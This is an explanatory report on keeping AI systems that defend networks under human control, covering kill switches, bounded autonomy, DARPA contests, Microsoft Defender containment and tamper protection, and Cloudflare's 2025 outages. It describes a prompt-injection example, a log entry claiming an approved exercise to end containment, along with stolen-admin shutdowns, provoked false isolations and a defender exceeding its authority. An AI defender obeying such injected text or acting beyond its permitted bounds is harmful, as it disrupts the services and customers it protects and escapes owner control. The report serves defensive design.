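# Keeping AI systems that defend critical digital infrastructure under human control during an attack

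## What it means to control an AI system that defends a network

Critical digital infrastructure consists of shared computing services that other organisations depend on. It includes data centres, cloud platforms that rent out computing power and storage, content delivery networks that keep copies of websites close to their readers, name services that translate web addresses into the numeric addresses of machines, and identity services that check who is logging in. A hospital and a bank may operate none of these services themselves, but both can lose service within the same minute if a service they share fails.

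Attackers probe these services constantly. Operators defend them with a security operations centre, the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Increasingly, the tools do some of the responding. An AI defender is an AI system that detects attacks on computer systems and recommends or carries out the response. It may be a statistical model that scores how unusual each login is, or an agent built on a large language model that reads logs and issues commands. In either case, the work consists of detecting, deciding and acting, and a person who wants to control the system has to know at which of these steps it went wrong.

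### One stolen account

Suppose an attacker tricks an engineer at a cloud provider into typing her password into a fake login page. At two in the morning, the attacker logs in to her account from a country where she has never worked. Ten minutes later, the attacker creates a new access key, then starts reading customers' stored data.

None of these events proves much alone, because engineers travel, create keys and read storage in their normal work. The defender has to connect the events. According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for an autonomous defence agent, this is one of the main difficulties of the job because many attacks show up only across a sequence of observations, so the system must keep old evidence without mixing in unrelated events.

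The defender must then decide how to respond, though the evidence may be the same whether a thief has the account or a colleague has woken the engineer on holiday to fix an outage. The defender could keep watching, demand a second proof of identity, end the account's open sessions, suspend the account, or isolate the laptop as well. The last two are forms of containment, which means cutting a suspected machine, account or connection off from the rest of the network. Waiting gives a thief time to steal more customer data, but suspending the account locks out the engineer if she is the one using it to repair the outage.

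Some accounts make the choice harder. *BlueSTAR* describes an account that much of the network relies on, because services, scheduled jobs and administrators' saved sessions all keep a copy of its password. Administrators would also need this account to recover the domain (the central directory of users and machines). Suspending it stops an attacker who has stolen the password, but may also break everything that logs in with the account and leave administrators unable to recover the domain. Containment alone is no longer enough in this case, and a human operator has to step in.

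### Four questions and four tools

A system is controllable if authorised people can limit, correct, stop and reverse its actions in time, including while it is under attack. This definition gives four questions to ask about the engineer's account.

- May the system take this action? Somebody has to have settled beforehand whether the defender can suspend engineers at all, or only ordinary users.
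- Can an authorised person intervene in time? A suspension takes effect in about a second. A reviewer who opens the case twenty minutes later can correct it but cannot prevent it.
- Can anyone undo the action? Reinstating an account is easy. Nobody can give back the hours of an outage that the suspension prolonged.
- Can investigators reconstruct the decision afterwards? They need the evidence the defender had, the rule or model version that acted on it, and the exact command. Without these the operator cannot tell whether the next suspension will be wrong for the same reason.

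The last question gets harder to answer as systems become more autonomous. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-step scale of autonomy. Systems at the top of the scale plan, act and learn continuously, and the survey rates their risk as very high and describes their behaviour as hard to audit.

Operators have several tools for control, which people often conflate. An override is an authorised human decision that replaces or cancels one of the system's actions, as when the duty manager reinstates the engineer the system suspended. The system keeps running after an override, so it can suspend her again a minute later unless somebody changes its information or its permissions.

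A kill switch is a mechanism that quickly disables a system or one of its functions. Here it might turn off all automatic suspensions. This would not restore accounts the defender had already suspended, and it would leave the network without that protection while the thief may still be inside. The switch's designer must also decide what happens to logins and traffic when the defender stops working, whether someone shut it off or it broke. A system that fails open lets traffic through unchecked on an error, one that fails closed blocks it, and one that fails stale keeps using the last configuration known to work. For an identity service, failing open may let the thief in, while failing closed may lock out every customer.

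Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state known to work, for example by restoring last night's access rules. It undoes a bad change, but it can also reopen a security hole that the change closed.

Bounded autonomy is permission to act without approval only on listed targets, with listed actions, under stated conditions. The provider sets these limits before an attack. For example, it might let the defender end any session and suspend any ordinary user, but forbid it to touch the recovery account. Research designs such as *SecODD* (2026) and C-MADF try to state such limits formally.

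### Obeying the owner, refusing the attacker

An intruder with an administrator's password has a strong reason to look early for the AI defender's off switch, because the rest of the attack is easier once the defender is off. An emergency stop on a factory line carries less of this risk. It can be large, red and within everyone's reach because hardly anyone near the line gains from a needless stop.

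The people responsible for an AI system that defends a network must be able to stop it, because a system that nobody can stop endangers its owner. They must also prevent attackers from stopping it. Commercial products such as Microsoft Defender already include protection against being turned off. But attackers often pose as people with authority. If an attacker steals the account of an engineer who is allowed to stop the system, the stop command will carry valid credentials, even though the person giving it has no right to do so.

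Control can fail in four ways, and it pays to keep them apart.

**The owner's command does not arrive.** The operator decides to stop the defender but cannot reach its console, because the console depends on an identity service that the attack has disabled. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack disables several safeguards thought to be independent. The usual remedy is break-glass access, an emergency route to a system's controls when the normal route is unavailable.

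**The defender accepts the attacker's command.** The attacker may use stolen credentials. If the defender is built on a language model, the attacker can also use prompt injection, planting text in the data the system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. For example, the attacker might write in a log entry that the strange logins are an approved exercise and that all containment should end.

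An attacker can mislead the defending AI system with false data. The attacker shapes the traffic so that real customers look hostile, and the system blocks them. This causes the outage the attacker wanted, even though nobody gave the system an improper order and it acted within its permissions.

**The defender exceeds its authority.** The defender suspends the recovery account even though the owner is reachable and the data are accurate, perhaps because an administrator gave the defender wider permissions than the policy allows. This can happen without an attacker.

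Fixing one kind of control failure can make another worse. A second emergency route to the controls helps when the owner's command cannot get through, but it also gives an attacker another route to try. Requiring two people to approve every shutdown makes a stolen password less useful, but it slows the owner down when speed matters most. Authentication does not help when the defender is acting on false data, because there is no false command to reject. An operator who reports only that the defender "can be switched off" has therefore said little about most of the ways control can fail.

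### From advice to unattended action

How much this matters depends on how much the defender may do alone. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviews 274 papers on security and language-model agents and sorts the systems into four levels of autonomy. At Level 0, the system only makes recommendations, such as suspending the engineer, and an analyst decides whether to act on them. At Level 1, it assists a human operator as a copilot. At Level 2, it does parts of the work independently and asks for approval at critical points, so it might end the sessions and then wait for permission to suspend the engineer. At Level 3, it plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

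These levels describe the authority designers give a system, not its model's ability. The same model can power a Level 1 copilot and a Level 3 agent, and the only difference may be whether a person approves commands before they run. This makes the system easier to control, because its authority is much easier to change than its model's ability.

The levels don't distinguish between carrying out a decision and making one. A firewall rule that blocks an address after ten failed logins also runs unattended, but it causes little concern because the person who wrote the rule made the decision. Balsillie Papers' *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* draws the line by where decision authority sits. Older automation executes actions that somebody approved in advance, whereas agentic AI weighs the context and chooses among several permitted responses. An operator can tell what the firewall rule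 will do by reading it, but can know only which responses the agent is permitted to use, not which one it will choose in a given attack.

### Two contests without operators

The best-documented early trial of unattended network defence was a competition, the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. More than 100 teams had started, and seven machines reached the final. They competed on a purpose-built, air-gapped network (one with no outside connection), according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* programme page. For more than eight hours, the machines searched unfamiliar software for flaws, patched their own copies and attacked their rivals', aiming to do in seconds what usually takes months, according to DARPA's announcement of the winners (2016). The rules banned human help. In the qualifying round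 a year earlier, the organisers disqualified any team that used it, according to *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) by Trail of Bits, a security company that took part.

The scoring is the part that bears on control. As its designers Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, pointed out, it is very easy to produce a perfectly secure program: make one that does nothing. They therefore scored each service, in each of 96 rounds, as a product:

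score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1. It fell when a patched program failed automated tests of its functions or used noticeably more memory or processing time than the original. Security was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 towards 2 as the machine's own attack defeated more rivals. The score for each service was the product of these three terms, so a patch that broke the service reduced its score to zero, however secure the patched program was. Installing any patch also meant losing a full round of availability, which represented the downtime a real operator would suffer.

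This penalized damage caused by a machine's own defenses, and the machines incurred that penalty. Price and colleagues found that at least two teams had significantly degraded their own services with flawed patches. One machine left broken patches in place despite reports of zero availability, because a last-minute change by its builders had removed the logic for reacting to such reports. Another did react by restoring the original program, but it sometimes removed patches that worked perfectly. An unrelated service on the same host was using too much processor time, and the machine treated the slowdown as a sign that the patch was bad. The machine had produced this misleading signal itself, without an attacker feeding it false data.

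Machines would often have scored higher by acting less. Rivals proved a flaw in only 20 of the 82 sets of programs, so a machine that patched only after a successful attack would have scored higher than one that patched in advance. In *The Only Winning Move*, the pseudonymous security analyst fuzyll (2016) used the published score data to calculate that a machine that did nothing would have earned 258,500 points, enough for third place and a prize of $750,000. The machine that actually came third scored 254,452. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042, even though it did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds.

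fuzyll gives two caveats. The calculation assumes that the organisers scored each round accurately. It also counts only attacks that succeeded against a real competitor, so it may overstate how well a machine that never patched would have done, since that machine might also have been vulnerable to attacks that every competitor had patched against. The result also depends on how heavily the designers penalised downtime and on how few attacks succeeded. Ko (2020) wrote in *Cyber Autonomy* that the contest had proved the feasibility of cyber autonomy. That seems right only in the narrow sense that machines could find and patch flaws unaided. The scores with and without patching were fairly close, so they don't clearly show whether the machines' patching left the network better off.

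DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, repeated the exercise with large language models and real open-source software. The seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the teams could not touch their systems after deploying them. The results were much stronger than those of nine years earlier would have suggested. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, and that patches took 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

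(The announcement at one point gives the patching rate in the final as 68% of the flaws the systems identified. The number fits only as a share of all 63; of the 54 they found, they patched about 80%.)

Again the organisers tried to discourage harmful repairs. Patches counted three times as much as finding flaws alone, and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Scoring* makes clear that the aim was patches that kept the software working. But the penalty for inaccurate work was small. Zhang and colleagues report that a system whose submissions on a task were right half the time lost 6% of its points for that task, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. That is sensible in a contest meant to encourage experiment, but it would not suit a payment network, whose operator would quickly end the programme if half the automatic changes were wrong.

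Both contests are good evidence that machines can do defensive work without people. Neither tested controllability, because the format of both kept people out, so they offer no evidence about whether people can stop a machine that is defending badly. Excluding people was acceptable because the arena was closed, and a bad patch lost points without affecting customers. The 2025 systems had no running service to protect and only submitted patches for scoring.

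### Speed and damage

*Autonomous Cyber Defense Introduces Risk* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2022) gives the standard reason for leaving people out of network defence. When ransomware or other malicious software spreads across an organisation, manual defences may be unable to respond in real time at the necessary scale, and the damage is done by the time people have found and repaired the breach. The paper concludes that autonomous defence becomes essential where human response is impractical or impossible. A NATO research group reached much the same view at a workshop in Prague in 2017. Its report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), calls for agents that patrol a friendly network and react far faster than a human could, before hostile software does major damage or evades them.

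Ligo, Kott and Linkov warn that the actions of autonomous defences may cause unintended harm, with functional, safety, security, ethical and moral consequences. One question before the NATO workshop was how to ensure that an agent takes no undesirable destructive action. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) reports that practitioners have hesitated to adopt autonomous security technology, in particular for fear that it would disrupt the services it should protect. An ordinary event could trigger such a disruption. In a hypothetical case in *SecODD*, an agent mistakes an approved bulk migration of files for ransomware and isolates a server that customers depend on.

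These arguments are about what could happen, and they don't include measured rates of either kind of harm. They conflict less than they seem to, because they apply most strongly to different actions. Speed matters most when the attacker is moving quickly, and some fast responses are easy to reverse. If the defender ends the engineer's sessions by mistake, she only has to log in again. Suspending the account on which recovery depends is just as fast, but a mistake there does far more harm. It therefore makes more sense for an operator to decide how autonomous a defender should be for each action and each target, as in bounded autonomy, than to choose one level for the whole system.

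An AI defender that selects and executes a response within milliseconds finishes before a human override could reach it. People can control such actions only by limiting beforehand what the system may do and by being able to reverse what it has done. A person monitoring the system can still prevent its next action.

Designers of defensive agents have so far mostly chosen caution. Shahriar and colleagues classified 47 offensive systems, built to find and exploit weaknesses, and 35 defensive ones by the levels described above:

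| Level | Authority | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recommends only | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | Copilot for a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | Acts on parts of the work, with approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | Acts from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

From this they report that 100% of the offensive systems could execute actions autonomously to some degree, compared with 85.7% of the defensive ones. This comparison understates the gap because it includes Level 1 systems, which are only copilots. At Level 3, the figures are 83.0% and 14.3%. The other 17.0% of offensive systems and 85.7% of defensive ones keep some form of human approval.

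Shahriar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to technical capability and partly to how much risk designers will accept. They write that fully autonomous response is uncommon because quarantining machines or disabling connections can have serious operational consequences. They also found 27 papers on detecting attacks but only 6 on responding to them.

These numbers describe two small groups of systems in research papers, not the products that companies have installed. Part of the gap may exist because offensive agents tend to run in sandboxes, where a mistake harms nobody, rather than because their builders are less cautious. But a criminal who uses such an agent against a real network has no customers there to protect and no reason to add an approval step. A Level 2 defensive system will stop at the critical point and wait for a person while the attack continues.

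## Microsoft Defender: automatic containment and the protected off switch

Microsoft Defender is a family of security products that companies use to protect their computers, accounts, email and cloud applications. When one of its functions, automatic attack disruption, detects an attack in progress, it cuts off machines and suspends accounts without waiting for approval, and the security operations centre reviews the result afterwards. Another function, tamper protection, prevents people and programs on a machine from switching off that machine's antivirus software.

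### From signals to containment

Microsoft describes three stages of automatic containment. Defender first collects signals from machines, accounts, email and online applications, and combines those that appear to belong to one attack into a single incident. It then identifies the machines and accounts that the attacker controls and is using to spread. Finally, it contains or disables them. Defender uses several kinds of model for this, including decision trees, neural networks, small language models and graph models, which represent the links between accounts and machines.

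Attack disruption acts on an incident as a whole, whereas a simpler product might block one thing at a time, such as an address that criminals have used before. In the case of the engineer with the stolen password, attack disruption would assess the login from an unfamiliar country together with the new access key and any odd activity on her laptop or in her mailbox. A single strange event should therefore not be enough to lock her out.

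The responses differ in how much legitimate work they interrupt. Microsoft's overview lists these:

| Action | What it does | What limits the disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Blocks traffic to and from a suspicious machine | Applies to that machine only |
| Contain address (preview) | Blocks the network address of a machine that Defender doesn't manage | Uses more specific blocking for critical machines |
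| Isolate device (preview) | Cuts most of a compromised machine's network traffic | Expires after a set time; the link to Defender stays open |
| Contain user | Makes protected machines refuse the account's logins, file access and connections | Temporary; the account stays enabled in the identity service |
| Disable user | Suspends the account itself | Applies to that account only |

Suspending an account like the one in *BlueSTAR* could break many services. Containing it instead blocks its use on the machines Defender protects. Microsoft says it aims these blocks at attack-related activity so that normal business communication can continue where possible.

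Microsoft gives an example of containing a user. About half an hour after an intrusion began, the attackers used a stolen account to try to encrypt other machines' files over the network. Defender could not stop them on the machine they were using because it did not manage that machine. But it had already flagged the account, so the machines it did manage refused the connection. Later that day the attackers tried again with other stolen accounts, and Defender contained those too. Microsoft chose to publish this success, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

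### What the owner can limit and undo

Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how a Security Administrator, or someone with a higher role, can exempt named accounts, groups of machines and network addresses from these responses. This is a loose form of bounded autonomy, because the system may act on anything that hasn't been excluded. A new payment server therefore comes under automatic containment unless somebody exempts it.

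Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection. An operator might sensibly exempt the account needed to recover the network, but if an attacker steals that account, Defender will not contain it automatically. According to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, the exemption also does not apply to responses triggered by custom detections, so such a response could still disable the account.

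The approval settings are easy to misread. An administrator can give a group of machines a "semi" automation level, under which a person must approve some or all remediation actions. But Microsoft notes that attack disruption still acts on these machines without manual approval, so Defender can contain a machine without approval even when the administrator has selected "require approval for all folders". To exempt the group, the administrator must choose "no automated response", which also ends automated investigation for those machines.

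To turn off attack disruption altogether, a customer opens a support case with Microsoft and briefly explains why. Alerts then continue, but automatic actions stop. Microsoft's instructions give no timeframe for this change, so relying on it as a kill switch would be risky. If Defender began isolating healthy machines, the security team would instead have to add exclusions and release the machines already isolated.

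The team can easily release a machine or account if it can reach the Defender portal, the website where it manages the product. Microsoft tells analysts to select the machine or account on the incident page, then choose to release or re-enable it. It warns them to finish investigating first, since an early release could let the attacker resume. An isolated machine stays connected to the Defender service, so it can still receive the release command. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* adds that isolation ends automatically after a defined period. This protects an owner who cannot reach the controls, though an intruder might wait for the isolation to end.

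The portal can also fail. An outage on 2 December 2025 kept many organisations from security alerts and threat-hunting data, reportedly for more than ten hours, according to *H-ISAC TLP White Informational* (2025), a notice from Health-ISAC, the health sector's group for sharing security information. A team that depended on the portal would have had difficulty finding and releasing a wrongly isolated machine during the outage.

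A containment sometimes ends without anyone deciding to end it. Microsoft warns about customers' own scripts, such as one that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Such a script could re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled, giving the attacker access to it again.

Investigators can see past actions in the Action center, a page in the portal. A separate tab shows whether each action is still in force, when it started and which alert triggered it. Microsoft also provides a searchable table of disruption actions across the whole organisation. Microsoft's description of these records does not mention the version of the detector that fired, which an investigator would want after a faulty update to tell which containments to distrust.

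Microsoft has recently expanded what the system may do on its own. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced vulnerability shielding, which places temporary restrictions on machines with unpatched flaws. The feature is in preview and on by default. During an active attack, it applies restrictions without approval. At other times, it simulates the effect of each restriction on 90 days of real activity, and administrators must approve the restriction, according to Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* (2026). Administrators can also exempt machines and reverse restrictions. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (2026) explains why the software acts before machines are patched, reporting that 38% of critical exposures from Microsoft's monthly updates remain unpatched after five days.

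This is a reasonable place to put the boundary, since delay does more harm during an attack. It also gives the system more authority whenever it classifies activity as an attack, so an attacker has a reason to influence that classification.

### What the 99% figure measures

Microsoft says Defender maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions, based on production data. It defines confidence as detector precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. New detectors first run in audit mode. Microsoft then releases them gradually if they meet its quality requirements, and its experts review the detectors' actions.

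Precision is easily confused with the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that a system catches. A detector that raised one correct alarm in a year and no false ones would have 100% precision even if it had missed fifty attacks. Precision also doesn't measure how bad the errors are, because wrongly containing a laptop counts the same as wrongly containing a payment server.

Microsoft has published two different confidence figures for the system. One post gives "over 99% confidence", while according to another, the system acts only above 99.99% confidence that an attack is present. Both posts give an average of three minutes to disrupt ransomware. If both percentages measured precision, the first would mean up to one mistake in 100 and the second up to one in 10,000. They may measure different things, since a system can be right that an attack is under way and still contain the wrong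 machine.

All these figures come from Microsoft. Its overview cites no independent check of the 99% and does not give the number of wrong containments behind it. In 2022 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, tested Defender with simulated attacks based on two known attack groups, and Microsoft reported that its product covered the full attack chain. That test came before user containment. Simulated attacks also show only whether a product notices attackers, so they don't measure how often it isolates uncompromised machines during an ordinary month.

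Microsoft also reported that the share of ransomware attacks reaching the encryption stage had fallen threefold over two years, according to TechTarget. The same report said that encounters with such attacks had risen 2.75 times in a single year. Together, the figures suggest that roughly as many networks were encrypted as before, although the two periods don't match exactly. A customer under attack was still less likely to have its data encrypted, but other defences may also have improved, so the lower share can't be attributed to automatic containment alone.

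### Ten wrong isolations for two right ones

A hypothetical example shows why 99% precision is hard to reach. A company has 10,000 machines, and attackers compromise 2 of them in a month. The company's detector catches 95% of compromised machines and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of healthy ones. The company isolates every machine that triggers an alarm.

correct isolations = 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

wrong isolations = 9,998 × 0.001 ≈ 10

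The detector correctly classifies 99.9% of healthy machines, but around five in six of its isolations are mistakes, a precision of 1.9 / 11.9, or about 16%. Healthy machines outnumber compromised ones by almost 5,000 to 1, so even a 0.1% error rate among them produces more alarms than the attackers do.

To reach 99% precision with the same detection rate, the company could have only 0.019 wrong isolations a month, or one in a little over four years. The false-alarm rate would have to fall about 500-fold. Precision also depends on how many machines are compromised. If attackers compromised 20 machines instead of 2, the original detector would make 19 correct isolations and 10 wrong ones, which would raise its precision to 66% with no change to the software. An average across all of Microsoft's customers may therefore overstate the system's precision at a company that is rarely attacked.

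Combining signals can achieve such low error rates. Suppose the company isolates a machine only when two detectors agree, each with the rates above. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag about one in a million healthy machines, which gives 0.01 wrong isolations a month. Both will catch a compromised machine about 90% of the time, which gives 1.8 correct isolations. Precision rises from 16% to 99.4%, but the company misses a few more attacks.

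That improvement depends entirely on the errors being independent, and in practice they may have a common cause. York University's notice *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost* (2025) reports that a faulty update to Defender's detection data in November 2025 caused a wave of false detections of two ordinary Windows programs. ITPro's *Microsoft Defender drops "downpour" of false ransomware alerts on customers* describes an earlier update that triggered false ransomware alerts for about two hours. TechSpot reports that Defender blocked Google search links as malicious for about seven and a half hours on 2 September 2026. These reports don't describe mass isolation of machines, but they show that one mistake at the vendor can cause false alarms at many customers at once, which a monthly average of ten would hide.

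### Provoking a containment

The 0.1% in the example is how often healthy machines look suspicious during normal work. It no longer applies once an attacker tries to make healthy machines look suspicious.

Suppose an intruder controls one laptop at the company and wants to stop the company from taking payments. The intruder cannot break into the 200 machines that handle payments, but can create activity that makes them appear to be part of the attack. For one hour, this raises the chance that Defender wrongly isolates each machine from 0.1% to 20%. Defender correctly isolates the intruder's laptop, but it also isolates about 40 payment machines, which shuts down a fifth of the company's payment system.

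Requiring two detectors to agree helps much less here, because the same intruder is producing both signals. Errors the intruder causes also do more harm than an equal number of accidental ones, because the intruder picks the machines the company most needs, whereas accidental errors fall more or less at random, mostly on laptops.

A simpler attack uses a stolen password for an account that dozens of services use. The attacker can misuse the account openly until Defender disables it, which makes the services fail. Defender has made no error, since the attacker did control the account, so this outage would count in favour of the 99% figure.

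Narrow and temporary actions reduce the damage, which is a reason to contain such an account instead of disabling it. The company could also cap how many machines the system may isolate in an hour before a person has to agree. A cap of ten would prevent about 30 of the 40 wrong isolations. In a real ransomware outbreak, it would also make the defender wait for approval after ten machines while the encryption kept spreading. Operators might set different caps for laptops and payment servers, since mistakenly isolating a server does much more harm.

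### Keeping the intruder away from the switch

According to Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection*, intruders try to disable a machine's security software, which makes it easier to reach data and install malware. Microsoft adds that a tampering attempt usually indicates a larger attack, so Defender raises an alert when it detects such an attempt.

Tamper protection locks Defender's most important settings. While it is on, nobody working on the machine can turn off real-time scanning, behaviour monitoring, the connection to Microsoft's cloud checks, updates or automatic action against threats. Administrator rights are enough to change these settings on a home computer, according to Microsoft's *Prevent changes to security settings with Tamper Protection*, but not on a company's managed machines. There, the security team controls tamper protection centrally, through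 the Defender portal or device-management tools such as Intune.

This moves the authority to switch off protection from the machine to the organisation. An attacker who tricks an employee into running a malicious program still lacks that authority, even with administrator rights on her laptop. The design depends on laptops being much easier to take over than the security team's accounts, which is usually true.

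Tamper protection can also hinder the system's owner. Microsoft warns that a change to a protected setting may appear to succeed even though tamper protection has blocked it. An administrator using an older management tool could therefore believe she had changed a setting on 500 machines when she had changed none. Administrators can temporarily turn tamper protection off centrally, but the change doesn't reach machines that are offline at the time.

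### Four hours of permission

For legitimate repairs, Microsoft recommends leaving tamper protection on and using troubleshooting mode. Suppose Defender's antivirus keeps blocking the software that runs a hospital's scanners. An administrator with permission to manage security settings opens the scanner computer's page in the portal and turns on troubleshooting mode. A local administrator can then change settings that policy normally locks, including tamper protection, to find which one is causing the block.

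Microsoft limits this override to four hours at a time and eight hours a day on each machine. The local administrator still cannot turn off or uninstall the antivirus software itself. Defender records the settings at the beginning and just before the end, keeps logs in between, and notifies the machine's user. When the time runs out, the settings automatically return to what they were.

The automatic return is the best part of the design. Temporary exceptions to security rules tend to become permanent because nobody has the job of removing them, and here removal needs no further decision. An intruder who misuses the mode also leaves a record and gets only a few hours on particular machines, rather than the whole organisation indefinitely. Microsoft says that at launch the window was three hours and each command worked once, on a single machine. Administrators can now also turn the mode on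 for groups of machines, which is convenient but gives an intruder with the right permission more to gain.

Troubleshooting mode is too slow to interrupt an attack response. It can take up to 15 minutes to start, against the three minutes that Microsoft gives as its average for disrupting ransomware. It also controls a different part of the product. Attack disruption can act on a machine whatever state its antivirus software is in, as Microsoft notes, so weakening the antivirus on the scanner computer would not stop Defender from containing it. A hospital that wanted to prevent that would need an exclusion, set up beforehand. (SecODD and C-MADF, two research designs, try to define more precisely whether a person can intervene in time.)

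### One approver or two

Some simple arithmetic, again with invented numbers, helps to decide whether a second approver is worth the delay. The owner loses money when a legitimate stop fails and when an attacker's stop succeeds:

expected yearly loss = (owner's stops × chance each fails × cost) + (attacker's attempts × chance each succeeds × cost)

Suppose a failed stop by the owner does 10 units of harm, because the defender goes on isolating healthy machines, and a successful stop by an attacker does 20, because the network loses its protection during a break-in. The attacker tries once every two years. If one approver can stop the system, the owner's stops fail 1% of the time and the attacker's attempts succeed 5% of the time. Requiring two approvers cuts the attacker's success rate to 0.5% but raises the owner's failure rate to 10%, because one of the two may be asleep or locked out.

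| | Owner needs 0.1 stops a year | Owner needs 6 stops a year |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.01 + 0.50 = **0.51** | 0.60 + 0.50 = **1.10** |
| Two approvers | 0.10 + 0.05 = **0.15** | 6.00 + 0.05 = **6.05** |

An owner who needs the switch once in ten years is better off with two approvers, while an owner who needs it every two months is much better off with a single approver. The two arrangements work equally well at 0.5 stops a year. That break-even rate rises in proportion to the number of attacks, so it would be one stop a year if the attacker tried once a year.

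This suggests that in a product like Defender, a single analyst should be able to release a wrongly isolated laptop, but two people should have to agree to turn off protection for the entire organisation. Analysts may need to release laptops every week, and a mistake exposes only one machine. Hardly anyone needs to turn off organisation-wide protection, and an attacker would gain a great deal from it.

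The result depends on accurate failure rates, which owners rarely know. They may estimate a 1% chance that a stop fails without having tested it recently. Kill switches do fail when people use them, as one did at the internet company Cloudflare in 2025. The calculation also uses averages. A hospital might pay more than the average loss would justify to avoid a night when a ransomware gang is inside its systems and it has no protection.

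### If the attacker steals an administrator's account

The main objection to this design is that an attacker may have stolen an administrator's account. A Global Administrator or Security Administrator can turn tamper protection off for the whole organisation from the Microsoft portal, so an attacker with either account doesn't need to defeat the lock on each machine. A Security Administrator can also exempt accounts and machines from automatic containment, including any the attacker is using.

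The objection is right about an organisation where one account is enough, and Microsoft's own incident findings strengthen it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) quotes the company's annual report as blaming "too much standing access, too loosely enforced", meaning that people hold powerful permissions all the time instead of only when they need them. Microsoft recommends giving each account only the privileges it needs, which leaves fewer powerful accounts to steal, but somebody still has to hold them.

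If a second person must approve an administrator's shutdown request, one stolen account is no longer enough to turn off the protection. Microsoft's pages on tamper protection list a required role but don't mention a second approver. Managing tamper protection through Intune gives partial protection, because the switch in the Defender portal then no longer turns it on or off. This helps only if different people control Intune and the Defender portal.

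The second approver also needs separate credentials, because the loss calculation depends on the second account being hard to obtain after the first. The attacker's 0.5% chance against two approvers can be read as a 5% chance of obtaining the first account, followed by a 10% chance of obtaining the second. But an attacker who is already inside is well placed to find more accounts. In 52.2% of the intrusions that began with valid accounts, attackers went on to collect more credentials, according to Microsoft data in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Those credentials didn't necessarily belong to people who could approve a shutdown, so the figure doesn't replace the 10%, but it does make it a poor assumption that the two accounts would be compromised independently.

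Suppose both approvers log in through the same identity service, and the first account can reset the second account's password. The attacker's chance of getting the second account might then be 80%, which makes the chance of getting both 4%. For the owner who needs 0.1 stops a year, the expected loss with two approvers rises from 0.15 to 0.50, compared with 0.51 with one approver. The second approval would delay each stop and add almost no protection.

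To keep the benefit, the second approver should use a different device and a login that the first administrator cannot reset, preferably one that does not depend on the company's main identity service. An independent login would still work if an attack took that service down, so it could also serve as emergency ("break-glass") access. The company would then have another powerful account to guard and must periodically check that its holder can still log in.

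## Cloudflare's two outages in 2025: a faulty model file and a failed kill switch

Cloudflare had two large outages in late 2025, both while it was rushing out defences against attackers. On 18 November, its network distributed a faulty file for a machine-learning model, and the servers that read it stopped delivering websites. On 5 December, engineers used a kill switch to turn off a test tool they didn't need at the time, and this broke the servers. No attacker caused either outage, and no AI system disobeyed instructions. But the owner of any AI defender relies on updates and an off switch like the ones that failed.

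When someone visits a website that uses Cloudflare, their request reaches a Cloudflare server first. A program on that server, called the proxy, checks the request for signs of an attack, then returns a stored copy of the page or fetches it from the website's own machines. If the proxy crashes, visitors can't reach the website, even if the website's own machines are working.

### Sixty features and a limit of 200

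The proxy's Bot Management module uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program. Customers write rules that use the score, for example to keep bots out of a ticket shop. Together, the model and the rules form a simple AI defender.

The model evaluates a request by its individual traits, called features, and a configuration file lists the features to use. Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network because attackers change their tactics quickly (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

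The fault began in the database that supplies the feature file. At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, as part of an effort to make the database more secure and reliable, engineers changed its permissions so that users could see descriptions of underlying tables they could already read. The query that built the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying which database the table was in. Before the change, the query found one table with that name, but afterwards it also found the underlying copy and listed the columns of both.

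The duplicate rows pushed the file over Cloudflare's limit of 200 features, which it had set because the proxy reserves memory for them in advance. Cloudflare had been using about 60. Prince says the rows more than doubled, but they would have had to more than triple to exceed 200, and he doesn't explain the difference.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. The new version detected that the file was too big, but its code didn't handle the resulting error, so the program crashed and visitors saw an error page. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked bots then turned away real visitors, because the rules treated a zero as a sign of a bot. A module that lets traffic through when it hits an error can still cause an outage if the next component treats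 a missing result as a reason to block the request.

### Looking for an attacker

| Time (UTC) | Event on 18 November |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear in customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Staff route two internal services around the failing proxy |
| 13:37 | Staff are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
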